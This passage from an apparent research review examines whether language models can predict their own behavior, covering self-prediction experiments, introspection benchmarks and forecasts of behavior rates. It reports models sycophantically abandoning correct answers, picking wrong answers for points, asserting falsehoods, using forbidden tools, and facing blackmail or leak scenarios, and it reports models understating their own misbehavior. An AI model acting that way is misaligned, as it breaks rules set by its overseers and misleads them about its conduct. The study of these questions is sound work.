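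This seems right, but it also makes the finding more modest. The reader who pressed the objection suggested that longer responses would be a better test. Someone who knows he dislikes violent films can predict, without composing the review in his head, that he will pan a slasher film. He is relying on a general fact about himself that applies to many situations he has never simulated. The questions the models failed, about film reviews and stories, were the ones that required something like this self-knowledge.

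Another reader compared the result to fitting two kinds of statistical model to two halves of a dataset. Two linear regressions would agree with each other more than with a logistic regression, but nobody would call that introspection. The researchers replied that the advantage wasn't inevitable, since GPT-3.5 before training predicted its own behavior worse than Llama did. Song and colleagues later developed a related objection, that models predict similar models better and every model is most similar to itself, and tested it on models without special training. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) accepts both sets of results as evidence that models are better at modeling themselves than other models, but not as evidence that they are aware of how they process anything.

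The reader also objected that scores near 50% are too low, because a model with access to its own answers should notice during training that the correct reply always matches what it would have said, and then get nearly everything right. Binder and colleagues replied that models do much better when they have to reproduce the whole answer. GPT-3.5 could do that fairly well, but struggled to extract a property from an answer it hadn't written out. They added that OpenAI's models don't always give the same answer twice even at temperature 0, so a perfect score wasn't possible. Both points make low accuracy weaker evidence that models have no self-knowledge, though neither shows that they have more than they can report.

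### Did the second model have a fair chance?

The second models didn't fully meet the requirements of Binder and colleagues' definition of introspection. Llama was the weaker model when it predicted GPT-4o, and the examples that stood in for the first model's training data contained only properties of its answers. GPT-4o learned that the second character of Llama's answer was "o", but not that the answer was "Togo". A model trained on the complete answers might predict better, but with enough of them it would start to become a copy of the model it was predicting.

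The wording of the test questions may also have misled the second model, GPT-4o. A LessWrong reader noticed that the questions all said "you", and Binder and colleagues confirmed that they had used the same wording for both models. GPT-4o was therefore asked about "your response" when the correct answer described GPT-4's. For the published version, the researchers trained GPT-4o to predict GPT-4 with prompts that said "another model" instead. Its accuracy went from 34.9% to 35.7%, still far below the 48.6% GPT-4 achieved when predicting itself.

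Even so, the second models may have gone on answering about themselves. The published version includes a grid that compares every model's predictions with every other model's behavior, and it shows that both second models predicted themselves better than the model they had been trained to predict. After GPT-4o was trained on Llama's answers, its predictions matched the trained Llama's behavior 32% of the time and its own behavior 42% of the time. After Llama was trained on GPT-4o's answers, its predictions matched GPT-4o's behavior 37% of the time and its own 45% of the time. No other model's predictions matched the behavior of that version of GPT-4o more than 35% of the time, so its better match with itself wasn't because it had become unusually easy to predict.

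The likely reason is that training taught the models how to answer this kind of question, and they then answered largely from their own policies, even when the examples came from another model. This strengthens the case that a model has an easy route to its own answers. But a second model that keeps predicting its own answers isn't making full use of the record of the first model's behavior, so its score underestimates what the record contains. The experiments therefore show that self-prediction was easier for these models than cross-prediction, but they don't show that no outsider could have done as well.

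A better comparison for self-prediction might be a forecaster that studies the model's record without having to produce the same kind of answers itself. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) covers predictions of how often models behave in certain ways, rather than what they will answer to one prompt. In that paper, an outside model given the target's measured history forecast the target's behavior better than the target did with the same history.

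### Later tests

*Would this change your answer?* (2026) applies the same design to yes-or-no claims about how a model's answers depend on what is in the prompt. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, and a small Llama model, each on claims about itself and on claims about the other. Training greatly improved the predictions, but each model judged claims about the other as well as the other judged claims about itself. This is evidence that models can learn facts about their own behavior from examples, but not that they have privileged access to those facts.

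This doesn't directly contradict the earlier results. Both models have about 8 billion weights, compared with the larger Llama's 70 billion, and GPT-3.5 had also shown almost no advantage. The claims also resemble the questions about pushback and other people's opinions more than the simple properties on which the earlier models had an advantage. The evidence is divided on the narrower question of whether models have privileged access when predicting the effect of a hint in the prompt. *Would this change your answer?* notes that Binder and colleagues found no such access but that a 2026 study by Li and colleagues did.

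A small experiment in *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) gives some support to the result about changed behavior. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to begin its replies to 500 questions with words assigned at random from a list of 50. They then asked it, "What will my first word likely be?" The model had never seen such a question in training, but it became better at naming the assigned word, and also at naming the second word. Because the words were random, the model couldn't find them by working out what a sensible reply would be.

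Anyone with the training examples could have looked up the words, so this result isn't evidence of privileged access either. The researchers also made the task easier by restricting the model's output to the 50 words. They attribute the result to the model learning to treat the answer to a prompt as the answer to a question about itself. The readers on LessWrong had proposed a similar explanation.

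### Which requirements the results meet

The first of the four requirements for a self-model that can support planning is that it be specific to the planner. The evidence for this is fairly good, and it doesn't depend on whether the comparison was fair to the second model. In Binder and colleagues' grid, the self-trained Llama's predictions matched its own behavior 49% of the time but matched the self-trained GPT-4o's behavior only 27% of the time. Predictions that described language models in general would have matched both about equally well.

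The predictions also depend on the situation, at least for simple properties, since the trained models on average beat the best score possible without using the prompt. But the tests used short prompts with short answers, and a planner would often need to know how it will behave over a long piece of work. After a small amount of fine-tuning changed their behavior, GPT-4o and GPT-4 predicted the new behavior. Llama did so for some properties but not others, and heavier fine-tuning destroyed the ability.

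A system that can run a copy of itself may not need to predict its own answers. It could give the copy the prompt and read the answer. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends this because models often fail to estimate what they would have decided in other circumstances. When planning, the system would still need to know when to run the copy and what to do with the answer.

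The remaining requirement is that self-predictions influence choices. In the main experiments, a model made a prediction in one conversation and behaved in another, so it could not act on its prediction. The coordination test did give the model a reason to use its predictions, but the training hardly helped.

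## Self-prediction without special training

Language models are not ordinarily trained to predict their own behavior, so a system that used an ordinary model for planning would have to rely on whatever self-knowledge the model happened to gain in training. Researchers measure this self-knowledge by questioning models with individual prompts, without giving them any special training first.

In 2024, Rudolf Laine and colleagues included self-prediction questions in the Situational Awareness Dataset. In one task, a model had to predict which of two rules it would follow when both fitted a scenario equally well. According to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, every model scored only slightly above chance. Several models, including Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4, did moderately well at predicting their outputs for hypothetical prompts.

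A model can score low because it misunderstood the question or because it predicted its own behavior wrongly. *The Self-Execution Benchmark* (2025) gives an example in which a user called Annie asks a model how it would respond to the prompt "Hi, my name is Eliza." The model might ask Annie whether she wants to change her name, or it might understand the question and still predict the wrong reply. Binder and colleagues' fine-tuning taught models what such questions mean, but it couldn't show how well the models could predict their own behavior beforehand.

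### The similarity objection

Binder and colleagues concluded that models have privileged access because each one predicted its own behavior better than another model did. Song, Hu and Mahowald object in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) that this could happen without privileged access. Every model is more similar to itself than to any other model, so a model that answers questions about behavior by saying what seems natural to it will tend to be most accurate about itself.

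Suppose a model answers 100 yes-or-no questions about what it would do and is right 80 times. A sister model behaves the same way in 95 of the 100 cases, and a model from another company does so in 60. If the first model's mistakes are unrelated to these differences, its answers will also match what the sister does in about 77 cases and what the other company's model does in about 56. The first model therefore appears to predict itself 24 points better than it predicts the other company's model, but only 3 points better than it predicts its sister. We can't tell from either gap how it got 80 answers right.

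Song, Hu and Mahowald therefore looked for a "same-model effect", in which a model's answers match its own behavior more closely than similarity between models alone would predict.

### Questions about grammar and the next word

They needed a case where the truth about a model is available without asking it. Language provides one, because a model assigns a probability to every string of words and researchers can read these probabilities directly from an open model. Take the sentences "The keys to the cabinet are on the desk" and "The keys to the cabinet is on the desk". If these are $S_1$ and $S_2$, the model's direct preference for the first is

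$$\Delta_{\text{direct}} = \log P(S_1) - \log P(S_2)$$

The researchers then asked the model which sentence was better and compared the probabilities of the replies "1" and "2". Models sometimes favor whichever option comes first, so they asked twice. If prompt $p_1$ lists $S_1$ first and prompt $p_2$ lists it second, the prompted preference is

$$\Delta_{\text{prompted}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\log \frac{P(\text{"1"} \mid p_1)}{P(\text{"2"} \mid p_1)} + \log \frac{P(\text{"2"} \mid p_2)}{P(\text{"1"} \mid p_2)}\right]$$

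For every pair of models A and B, including pairs in which A and B are the same model, they calculated the correlation between A's prompted preferences and B's direct preferences across all the sentences. A correlation of 1 means the two sets of preferences rise and fall together perfectly, and a correlation of 0 means they are unrelated.

The 21 open models came from four families, Llama, Qwen, Mistral and OLMo, and had between 1.5 billion and 405 billion weights. The OLMo models were especially useful because their developer, the Allen Institute for AI, had released versions that differ only in the random seed, which here set the order of the training text. The researchers measured similarity both by ranking types of relationship, from the model itself through seed variants down to unrelated models, and by calculating the correlation between two models' direct preferences.

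The grammar test began with 1,048 pairs of sentences, but the main analysis used only the 294 on which at least 5% of the models disagreed, because a question that every model answers alike can't show special self-knowledge. A model's answers were only loosely related to its own probabilities. The correlation never exceeded 0.25, even though the models mostly picked the grammatical sentence by either method. On average, a model's answers matched its own probabilities slightly better than those of unrelated models, by 0.03, and about as well as those of related models. Controlling for how similar the models' direct preferences were removed even the small advantage over unrelated models.

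Grammar might be too abstract, so in the second test models were asked which of two words better continued a text. One set of 1,000 items came from Wikipedia and another from news articles published after most of the models' training data ended. In both, one word was clearly right, as in "Some cosmetics additionally use olive oil as their", followed by "base" or "untrained". The other two sets were nonsense sentences and random strings of words, where neither word was correct, as with Binder and colleagues' lists of countries.

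There was no same-model effect in any of the four sets. The comparison among OLMo models shows how small the differences were:

| Material | Average correlation with other OLMo models | Change when a model is paired with itself |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar, pairs that models disagree on | 0.145 | −0.011 |
| Grammar, all pairs | 0.362 | +0.001 |
| Wikipedia sentences | 0.354 | +0.007 |
| News sentences | 0.395 | +0.003 |
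| Nonsense sentences | 0.155 | +0.006 |
| Random words | 0.180 | +0.008 |

None of the changes in the last column is statistically significant. The result also held when the researchers looked only at models with at least 70 billion weights.

### How much the language result rules out

Comparing seed variants may be too strict a test of privileged access. Their direct preferences on the grammar items were so similar that the researchers couldn't reliably distinguish the correlation between two variants from a model's perfect correlation with itself. The more alike two models behave, the less privileged access can help one predict itself better than it predicts the other. If they always behaved alike, each would predict the other exactly as well as itself, however much it knew about itself.

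Controlling for similarity can also hide evidence that a model draws on its own probabilities. Suppose a model's answers were only a noisy copy of those probabilities. They would match another model's probabilities only as far as the two models agreed, so the match would rise in a straight line with similarity, with the model's match to itself at the far end. The control would then leave no same-model effect, even though the answers came entirely from the model's own probabilities. The data don't fit such a line well, because unrelated models matched better than it allows. The answers seem to draw mostly on knowledge of English that all the models share.

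Many of the questions also weren't about the model. A model can legitimately answer "Is the following sentence grammatical in English?" using what it learned from textbooks. Some prompts asked which sentence the model itself was more likely to produce, and one added "as a large language model", but the researchers averaged the results over all the prompts.

Most importantly, knowing grammar is different from predicting one's own behavior. A small difference in probability between two sentences rarely affects what a model does for a user, so a model could be unaware of such differences and still know whether it would refuse a request or which option it would pick in a dilemma. Song, Hu and Mahowald acknowledge that other settings, such as larger closed models, might give a positive result.

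### Judging one's own temperature

Song, Lederman and colleagues asked models to judge whether a sentence had been generated at a high or low temperature. Their second test examined whether having just written the sentence helped. They used only sentences generated at temperatures of 0.5 or below and 1.5 or above, so that the right answer was clear. Each model judged a sentence just after writing it and also in a separate conversation, where it saw only the sentence and a description of the request. Other models judged the same sentences. Having just written the sentence gave a model no advantage over the other models.

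This is a poor test of whether a model can predict its answers. Temperature affects how a token is drawn after the network has computed its scores, so the computation of the first token doesn't depend on it, and the only trace it leaves is in the tokens already drawn. A model might still have an advantage in reading that trace, since it could in principle check whether it had given each word a high probability. The four models evidently didn't do this, but since no reader was more accurate than chance, the comparison was unlikely to show which reader knew more.

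### Introspect-Bench

The main positive result for untrained models comes from Introspect-Bench, a set of 796 items that four researchers at Carnegie Mellon University published in March 2026 in *Me, Myself, and π*. It has four tasks, and the models have to answer them without writing out any reasoning:

- In word prediction, a model names a particular word of the answer it would give to a question, such as the second.
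- In dilemma forecasting, it predicts how likely it would be to choose each of two actions after reasoning step by step.
- In prompt recognition, it sees one of its own answers and picks the question that produced it from several rewordings.
- In the clue task, it writes ten clues for a secret word, and a fresh copy of the model has to guess the word.

Models that did well on one task didn't always do well on the others. Llama 3.3 70B had the highest scores for word prediction (60.4%) and dilemma forecasting (70.3%), but scored only 42.2% on prompt recognition, where Grok 4.1 Fast led with 60.7%. All the models scored between 91% and 99% on the clue task. Good clues for a common word work for almost any reader, so a high score there is weak evidence of self-knowledge.

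The other scores are hard to interpret on their own. For word prediction, the researchers give no score for always guessing a model's most common word. Many answers begin with "The", which the prompt also uses as its example reply. For prompt recognition, the main text describes five candidate questions but the printed prompt lists three, so random guessing would score 20% or 33%. Several models scored below 40%.

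The evidence for privileged access comes from comparing each model's predictions about itself with the average of the other models' predictions about it. Models generally predicted themselves better than the others did (p = 0.021). A difference at least this large would arise about 2% of the time if models had no real advantage in predicting themselves. Qwen3-235B was much worse at predicting itself than the other models were at predicting themselves, but it still predicted itself better than they predicted it.

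General ability probably doesn't explain this. Every model serves as both a target and an outsider, so a capable model raises the average for outsiders as well as for self-prediction. This makes the design fairer than comparing one strong model with one weak one.

The similarity objection remains, because the researchers averaged over all the other models, most of which came from other companies, and didn't control for how similar any two models were. They also chose tasks on which models give different answers, so that models couldn't succeed through shared knowledge. This was sensible, but it makes similarity matter more. If each model predicts another by saying what it would do itself, it will be wrong wherever the two differ, and the benchmark contains many such cases. For the dilemmas, the researchers kept an item only if three models disagreed on it, and two of those three, Gemini 2.5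 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast, were also among the models they tested.

The printed prompts add to the doubt because they refer to the word "you" will output and the choice "your future self" will make. If the researchers gave the other models the same prompts, those models were predicting their own behavior, but their answers were scored as predictions about a different model. Binder and colleagues had the same problem at first, though changing the wording made little difference to their results.

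The existing data might partly answer the objection, because the benchmark includes three versions of Gemini Flash and three OpenAI models. If Gemini 2.5 Flash predicts its own behavior much better than Gemini 2.0 Flash predicts it, resemblance is a less likely explanation. An average over all the other models doesn't show this comparison.

### Forecasting a considered choice

The dilemma task also produced a result that doesn't depend on other models. The researchers recorded three sets of probabilities for each dilemma. The first, $p$, came from letting the model reason at length and then choose, averaged over ten runs. The second, $p'$, was the model's forecast of that choice, made without reasoning. The third, $p^*$, was its immediate answer to the dilemma, also without reasoning. They measured how far each of the quick answers was from the considered one with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

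$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_i p_i \log \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

which is zero when $q$ equals $p$ and grows as $q$ gives less weight to outcomes that $p$ considers likely. For GPT-5.2, the forecast was on average much closer to the considered choice than the immediate answer was.

GPT-5.2 can't have ignored the hypothetical wording, as LessWrong readers suspected Binder and colleagues' models of doing, because its forecast would then have matched its immediate answer. The result is also more relevant to planning than predicting the second letter of a word, because a planner often has to know what it will decide after thinking about a question it has no time to think about now.

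But the forecast may be better simply because it is less confident. Suppose the considered choice is 70% for action A and the immediate answer is 99%. The divergence of the immediate answer is 0.78, because it gives almost no weight to an action that the model would choose 30% of the time. A forecast of 60% has a divergence of 0.02, and even an uninformative forecast of 50% has a divergence of only 0.08. So if asking for a forecast merely makes a model more cautious, the forecast will beat an overconfident immediate answer even if the model cannot predict which action its reasoning will favor.

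A model could also infer that careful thought about a dilemma usually leads to a more balanced view, as it does for people and other models. The forecasting prompt encourages this inference by specifying that the future answer will follow detailed reasoning. Testing whether GPT-5.2's forecasts draw on self-knowledge would require comparing them with another model's forecasts of GPT-5.2's considered choices, or with GPT-5.2's forecasts for AI systems in general. The researchers instead looked for a mechanism, and linked the difference to a change in attention inside a smaller model.

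### Why the studies disagree

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, calls the results on privileged access mixed. The studies' measurements differ less than their conclusions. Before controlling for similarity, Song, Hu and Mahowald found that models' answers fit their own probabilities slightly better than they fit the probabilities of unrelated models. Introspect-Bench found a similar advantage but did not control for similarity. The studies mostly disagree about whether an advantage over unrelated models is evidence of privileged access.

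The results therefore depend largely on the choice of comparison model. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports another positive result without special training. It measured how much a model's explanations of its own behavior helped other models predict what it would do. A model's own explanations helped more than those written by models from other families, even when the other models were stronger. Some models might have had an advantage because they could draw on their written reasoning, but the effect also appeared in Google's Gemma 3 models, which don't produce any. Again, though, the comparison models all came from different families, so a model that just described what seemed natural to it would have had the same advantage.

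The task matters as well. Song, Hu and Mahowald's questions about English mostly have answers that every competent model knows, while Introspect-Bench asks about arbitrary choices. This can't be the whole explanation, because Song, Hu and Mahowald still found no same-model effect when they used random words with no right answer. But choosing between two words to follow a random string is an odd request, and the models' answers were only weakly related to any model's probabilities. A model might do better at predicting the next item in a list, where it has a definite tendency.

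The studies also use different statistics. A correlation across hundreds of items uses the strength of every preference, including many weak ones that would never affect an answer, whereas an accuracy score counts only whether the prediction was right. The p-value from Introspect-Bench combines four tasks and does not measure the size of the advantage. A fairer test, which none of these studies ran, would have seed variants of one model predict their own and each other's answers to questions where they often differ, and report how many more answers they predict correctly for themselves than for each other.

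The dispute matters less for planning, which doesn't require privileged access. A model's predictions about itself can be useful for planning even if they are right only because the model resembles itself. On this view, the important question is how accurate the predictions are, especially where the model's behavior is not what it would consider sensible.

### Newer models and more practical questions

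Two studies from 2026 tested newer models on such questions, though neither tests for privileged access. In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) built a nine-task benchmark and tested 18 models on it. Many of the questions are about whether an edit to a prompt would change the model's answer. They scored each model by how far it beat a baseline that, like Binder and colleagues', uses only that model's usual behavior. Models generally beat this baseline by a small margin, and more capable models weren't consistently better.

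In one example, the researchers added a short misleading statement to a school-level math problem. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both answered 623 without the statement. With it, GPT-5.5 answered 622 in nine of ten trials, and Gemini did so in all ten. When the researchers showed each model both versions and asked whether its answer would differ, both models said no.

Claude Opus 4.7 made a similar mistake about code. Given a programming exercise, it put the chance that it would use one of a list of built-in functions at 92%, because using "max" was the standard approach. It did so in one of five attempts. In the other four, it used an alternative that it had mentioned but considered unlikely. In both examples, the models seem to have predicted what a competent programmer or mathematician would do, just as Professor Procrastinate wrongly assumes that he works like his colleagues. Predicting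 itself rather than another model doesn't help a model avoid this kind of error, because its idea of a sensible answer differs from what it does.

Models do better at predicting whether they will refuse a request. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (Gondil, 2026) tested four models on 300 requests about sensitive topics such as weapons and fraud, each in several wordings. Each model first predicted whether it would refuse, then received the same request in a fresh conversation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right 95.7% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4 93.0%, GPT-5.2 88.9% and Llama 3.1 405B 80.0%.

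But most of the requests were easy to predict. Two thirds were safe or borderline, and models almost never refused even the borderline ones, so always predicting compliance would have been right about two thirds of the time. Anyone who has used a chatbot could also guess that it will refuse the most harmful requests. On requests that a model refused in some wordings but not others, accuracy fell to between 56% and 79%. Gondil didn't ask one model to predict another's refusals, so the study can't show whether the models knew anything that a well-informed outsider wouldn't.

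Some models erred mostly in one direction. Claude Sonnet 4 predicted a refusal and then complied 60 times, but predicted compliance and then refused only 3 times. Llama was good at distinguishing requests it would refuse from those it wouldn't, but it predicted too many refusals. A planner with a record of its past forecasts could correct for a steady bias like this. Confidence was a useful guide to accuracy for Sonnet 4.5, which gave its highest confidence rating to 85% of its predictions and was right on 98.3% of those. Llama's most confident predictions were right only 76.3% of the time.

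Telling a model to predict its own behavior while it works on a task doesn't necessarily help. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) describes an experiment in which a model had to change its own estimate of a house's price by editing the house's details. The researchers gave a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 a six-step plan that included predicting its response to each possible edit before choosing one. The share of edits that worked rose only from 21.4% to 23.3%, and the researchers noticed that the predictions were often wrong.

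They suggest that this is unsurprising. A model first learns to predict text about the world, and later training rewards it for good answers, but neither stage rewards it for correctly predicting what it would do in a different conversation. Binder and colleagues' self-prediction training supplies that reward, and Zeng and colleagues also raised models' scores through reinforcement learning on their own questions. Zeng and colleagues' tests across models suggest that the models learned more about their behavior without consistently gaining privileged access to its causes.

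## Predicting rates of behavior across many situations

Suppose a model works as a tutor and sometimes gives up a correct answer when a student objects. Each time this happens, it causes a $10 loss, which a second program can prevent by checking the tutor's work for $1 per conversation. The check is worth its cost in subjects where the tutor would give up a correct answer in more than 10% of conversations. If the rate is 5% in mathematics and 30% in law, the tutor should use the check only in law. It has to choose before any student has written anything, so it can't predict its response to a specific prompt and must instead predict how often it will give in across each subject.

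A rate like this is an average over many prompts. If $x_1, \dots, x_n$ are situations of one kind, and $f(y) = 1$ marks the outputs that count as giving in, the rate is

$$R = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\sum_{y:\, f(y)=1} \pi(y \mid x_i)$$

A model might estimate $R$ by simulating itself in a sample of typical situations. It might also rely on a general fact about itself, like the man who knows he will pan a slasher film. Binder and colleagues' training taught models to predict single short answers, but not whether they would give in to pushback.

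### Nine evaluations and fifteen kinds of forecast

In September 2026, Phil Blandfort and Urja Pawar published *Strangers to Themselves*, a large test of whether models can predict their own rates of behavior. It covers twelve entries from six companies. Six entries are small or mid-sized models, including Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-5.4-nano. The other six entries are Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each run with and without written reasoning.

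Three of the nine evaluations use exam questions from 57 subjects. They measure how often a model answers correctly, how often it abandons a correct answer when a user objects, and how often it picks an answer it believes is wrong because that answer earns more points. Another measures whether an applicant's age, sex or race changes the model's decisions about matters such as loans and parole. Two others measure how often a model asserts something it doesn't believe when a prompt pressures it to, and how often it uses a forbidden tool under pressure. In two more, the model is an airline's customer service agent, and a customer keeps demanding something the rules forbid. One measures how often the model breaks the rules, and the other how often it transfers the customer to a human. The last evaluation puts the model in scenarios where it could blackmail someone, leak documents or let a person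 die.

Each evaluation has several conditions, such as exam subjects, and each model has a measured rate of the behavior for each condition. Blandfort and Pawar scored a forecast by its correlation with the measured rates across conditions, so a good forecast has to show where the behavior is more common. A forecast that gives the same number for every condition scores 0. They compared fifteen ways of making forecasts. Some ask the model about itself, some ask it about AI agents in general, some have a different model make the forecast, and some don't ask a model anything.

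The measured rates are noisy. If a model really gives in to 30% of objections, a sample of 20 questions will often show 20% or 40%, so even a perfect forecaster wouldn't reach a correlation of 1. The researchers estimated the best achievable score, or noise ceiling, by simulating repeated measurements. If two such measurements have a correlation of $\rho$, the ceiling is $\sqrt{\rho}$. They excluded combinations of model and evaluation with $\rho$ below 0.5, because a bad score there might only mean there was nothing stable to predict.

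They also chose their prompts on one part of the data, wrote down what they expected to find, and then scored the remaining conditions once. Nine of their thirteen expectations held up as written, one held up partly, and three failed.

### Giving in, subject by subject

In the pushback evaluation, a model answers a multiple-choice question, and the user then insists that a different option is correct. The rate for a subject is the share of initially correct answers that the model abandons. When the researchers described this situation to Llama 3.3 70B and asked how many times out of 100 it would change its answer, it predicted 0 for every subject. In the subject that the paper uses as its example, Llama also predicted 0% for a capable AI assistant.

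Llama's real rates did vary between subjects, and the average of the other models' measured rates predicted them with a correlation of 0.37, without asking Llama anything. The researchers then showed Llama the exact questions and objections, asked for a prediction on each one, and averaged the predictions for each subject. This gave Llama what it needed to simulate itself, but the correlation between these averages and its real rates was only 0.20. If Llama were the tutor and relied on its first answer, it would never pay for a check.

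Across all the models and evaluations, the average correlations were:

| Basis of the forecast | Correlation with the model's behavior |
|---|---|
| Description of the situation, asked about itself | 0.04 |
| Description of the situation, asked about AI agents in general | 0.16 |
| Its own measured rates in other conditions | 0.19 |
| The same rates, given to a different model | 0.28 |
| The exact test items, asked about itself | 0.24 |
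| The exact test items, asked about AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves on the same items, averaged | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behavior, averaged | 0.53 |

More information helped. But even when models saw the exact items, the typical score was less than a third of the noise ceiling.

Testing the model in similar situations predicted its behavior no better. Blandfort and Pawar had another model write scenarios from the description of each condition, then measured how the tested model behaved in them. The average correlation was only 0.14, although it reached 0.56 for the scenarios about blackmail, leaks and deaths. So even a planner that can run a copy of itself has to come up with situations that resemble the ones it will face.

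### Removing the model from the question

Asking the same question about AI systems in general is called a generic-subject control. A model with useful knowledge about itself in particular should do better when the question is about itself. With the exact items, the model did slightly worse when asked about itself (0.24) than when asked about AI systems in general (0.28), but the difference is small enough to be chance.

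The description of the situation still addressed the model as "you" even when the final question was about AI agents in general, so a model might have simulated itself and reported the result as a fact about AI agents. Blandfort and Pawar rewrote the description and the question in the third person and repeated the comparison on the data they had used to choose their prompts. With the exact items, the correlation was 0.37 for questions about the model and 0.38 for questions about AI assistants in general.

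This doesn't completely answer the objection, because the items were still messages addressed to an AI assistant, and a model that reads one may start working out its own response. There is some evidence of this. In one follow-up, each model saw the exam questions and predicted how another model, identified by name, would score. Its predictions correlated better with its own results (0.28) than with the other model's (0.21). Similarly, Binder and colleagues' second models kept predicting their own behavior after training on another model's answers.

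A further test avoids the problem by comparing every model's forecasts about itself with every model's measured behavior. If models were simulating themselves, their forecasts should fit their own behavior clearly better than other models' behavior, whatever the wording. The average correlation was 0.27 with their own behavior and 0.25 with other models' behavior. In the earlier data, the better fit to their own behavior was concentrated in exam accuracy and the use of forbidden tools. The researchers expected to see this pattern again, but it was one of the expectations that failed on the final data.

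Models also predicted their own behavior about as well as other models' behavior when they read records of past behavior. Each of the six smaller models forecast the behavior of all six, including itself, from their measured rates in other conditions. The correlation was 0.24 when a model read its own record and 0.25 when it read another's.

These models mostly gave an estimate for AI assistants in general, which is a more serious problem for planning than a lack of privileged access. To plan, Professor Procrastinate needed to know his own rate, but he could get it from public records.

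### The flattering shift

Naming the model in the question changed its answers. On the six evaluations where a high rate means bad behavior, the model forecast rates for itself that were on average 15 percentage points lower than for AI agents in general, or 9 points lower when it was given the exact items. On exam accuracy, where a high rate is good, it forecast higher rates for itself, by 7 points without the items and 2 with them.

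Blandfort and Pawar suggest that a model asked what it would do tends to state a policy, such as "I would not", while a model asked about AI agents estimates a frequency. In their follow-up on wording, 72% of individual answers about the model itself were exactly 0. Changing only the subject of the question lowered this to 49%. Describing the misconduct more plainly could make the denials stronger. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's average forecast for choosing wrong answers fell from 75% to 0 when the question included an explanation that the behavior meant giving a wrong answer for points.

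The forbidden-tool evaluation shows why such denials are uninformative. Every model said it would never use the tools, so the answers didn't distinguish the models that used them from those that didn't. GPT-5.5 was right, since it didn't use one in any of the ten test conditions. The models that did use them understated their rates by an average of 42 percentage points.

The researchers recommend asking about AI agents in general because the answers are less biased, but the errors aren't smaller. Across all nine evaluations, forecasts from a description missed the true rate by an average of 25 percentage points when they were about the model itself and 27 when they were about AI agents. On choosing wrong answers for points, forecasts about the model itself were on average only 2 percentage points too low, while those about AI agents were 31 too high. Forecasts about AI agents are somewhat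 better at showing where a behavior is more common, but that doesn't help much if the tutor needs to know whether its rate is above 10%.

A planner could correct for forecasts that are consistently too low, just as it could correct for Claude Sonnet 4's tendency to predict too many refusals. But if the forecast is 0 for every situation, no correction can show which situations are worse.

### Larger models

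The larger models were not detectably better than the smaller ones at describing themselves. On the four evaluations that allowed a fair comparison, the larger models' correlations were 0.02 higher when they forecast from a description (95% confidence interval −0.12 to 0.17). With the exact items, the larger models averaged 0.36 and the smaller ones 0.32. Removing the model from the question did not make the larger models' forecasts worse, and their forecasts fit the smaller models' behavior about as well as the larger models' own.

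This result is weaker than the others because the interval includes improvements large enough to be useful. Across all twelve entries, models with higher exam accuracy tended to describe themselves better, but with so few entries, the correlation of 0.48 could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.12). The researchers also had to drop some of the larger models from several evaluations because those models never misbehaved in any of the situations, and rates that are all 0 can't be ranked.

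### How much survives a closer look

Not all the comparisons in the table are equally fair. Other models' answers about themselves predicted a model better than its own answers did, at 0.35 against 0.24, but the first figure comes from averaging many answers. Averaging removes noise. If $n$ models' answers each have a correlation $r$ with the target's behavior and $\rho$ with one another, their average has a correlation of

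$$r\,\sqrt{\frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}}$$

With ten models, $r = 0.25$ and $\rho = 0.4$, this gives 0.37. Averaging could therefore explain the whole advantage of the other models' answers. It can't explain the generic-subject result, where one model answers both questions, or the comparison of 0.27 with 0.25, where each model's answers are scored separately.

The average of other models' measured behavior has the same benefit, and someone has to measure all those models first. Blandfort and Pawar use it mainly to find out how much there is for a model to know about itself. If this average has a correlation of $r_{\text{pool}}$ with a model's behavior and the noise ceiling is $c$, the share of stable variation that is specific to the model is roughly

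$$1 - \left(\frac{r_{\text{pool}}}{c}\right)^2$$

This share is only about 0.04 for exam accuracy, because most models do poorly on the same subjects, and about 0.10 for choosing wrong answers to earn points. For these two behaviors, a planner would need nearly nothing beyond generic knowledge. The share is about 0.7 or higher for demographic bias and the two airline evaluations, so a model that described only the typical AI assistant would miss most of what the planner needs.

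The results for individual evaluations are much less uniform than the averages. All the forecasts in the first two columns use the exact items:

| Behavior | About itself | About AI agents | Other models' behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering exam questions correctly | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.83 |
| Giving in to pushback | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.67 |
| Choosing wrong answers for points | 0.29 | 0.38 | 0.89 |
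| Demographic bias | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| Asserting what it doesn't believe | 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| Using forbidden tools | 0.06 | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| Breaking the airline's rules | 0.11 | −0.09 | −0.09 |
| Handing the customer to a human | 0.22 | 0.02 | 0.38 |
| Blackmail, leaks and deaths | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.30 |

On both airline evaluations, models did better by 0.20 when the question was about themselves. These are among the evaluations where models differ most from one another, so self-knowledge would be most useful there. But each evaluation had only seven test conditions, and the models saw only the start of a long conversation. The differences may be due to chance, and the scores may be low only because long conversations are hard to forecast. A larger version of this test would be more informative than another test on exam subjects.

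The forecasts also contain a small signal that other models' behavior doesn't explain. This was measured with a partial correlation, which shows how well forecasts predict behavior after accounting for other models' behavior. When models forecast their own behavior given the exact items, it averaged 0.12 (confidence interval 0.05 to 0.20). Most of this came from demographic bias (0.15) and giving in to pushback (0.21). Blandfort and Pawar point out that careful reading of the items could produce such a signal without any self-knowledge.

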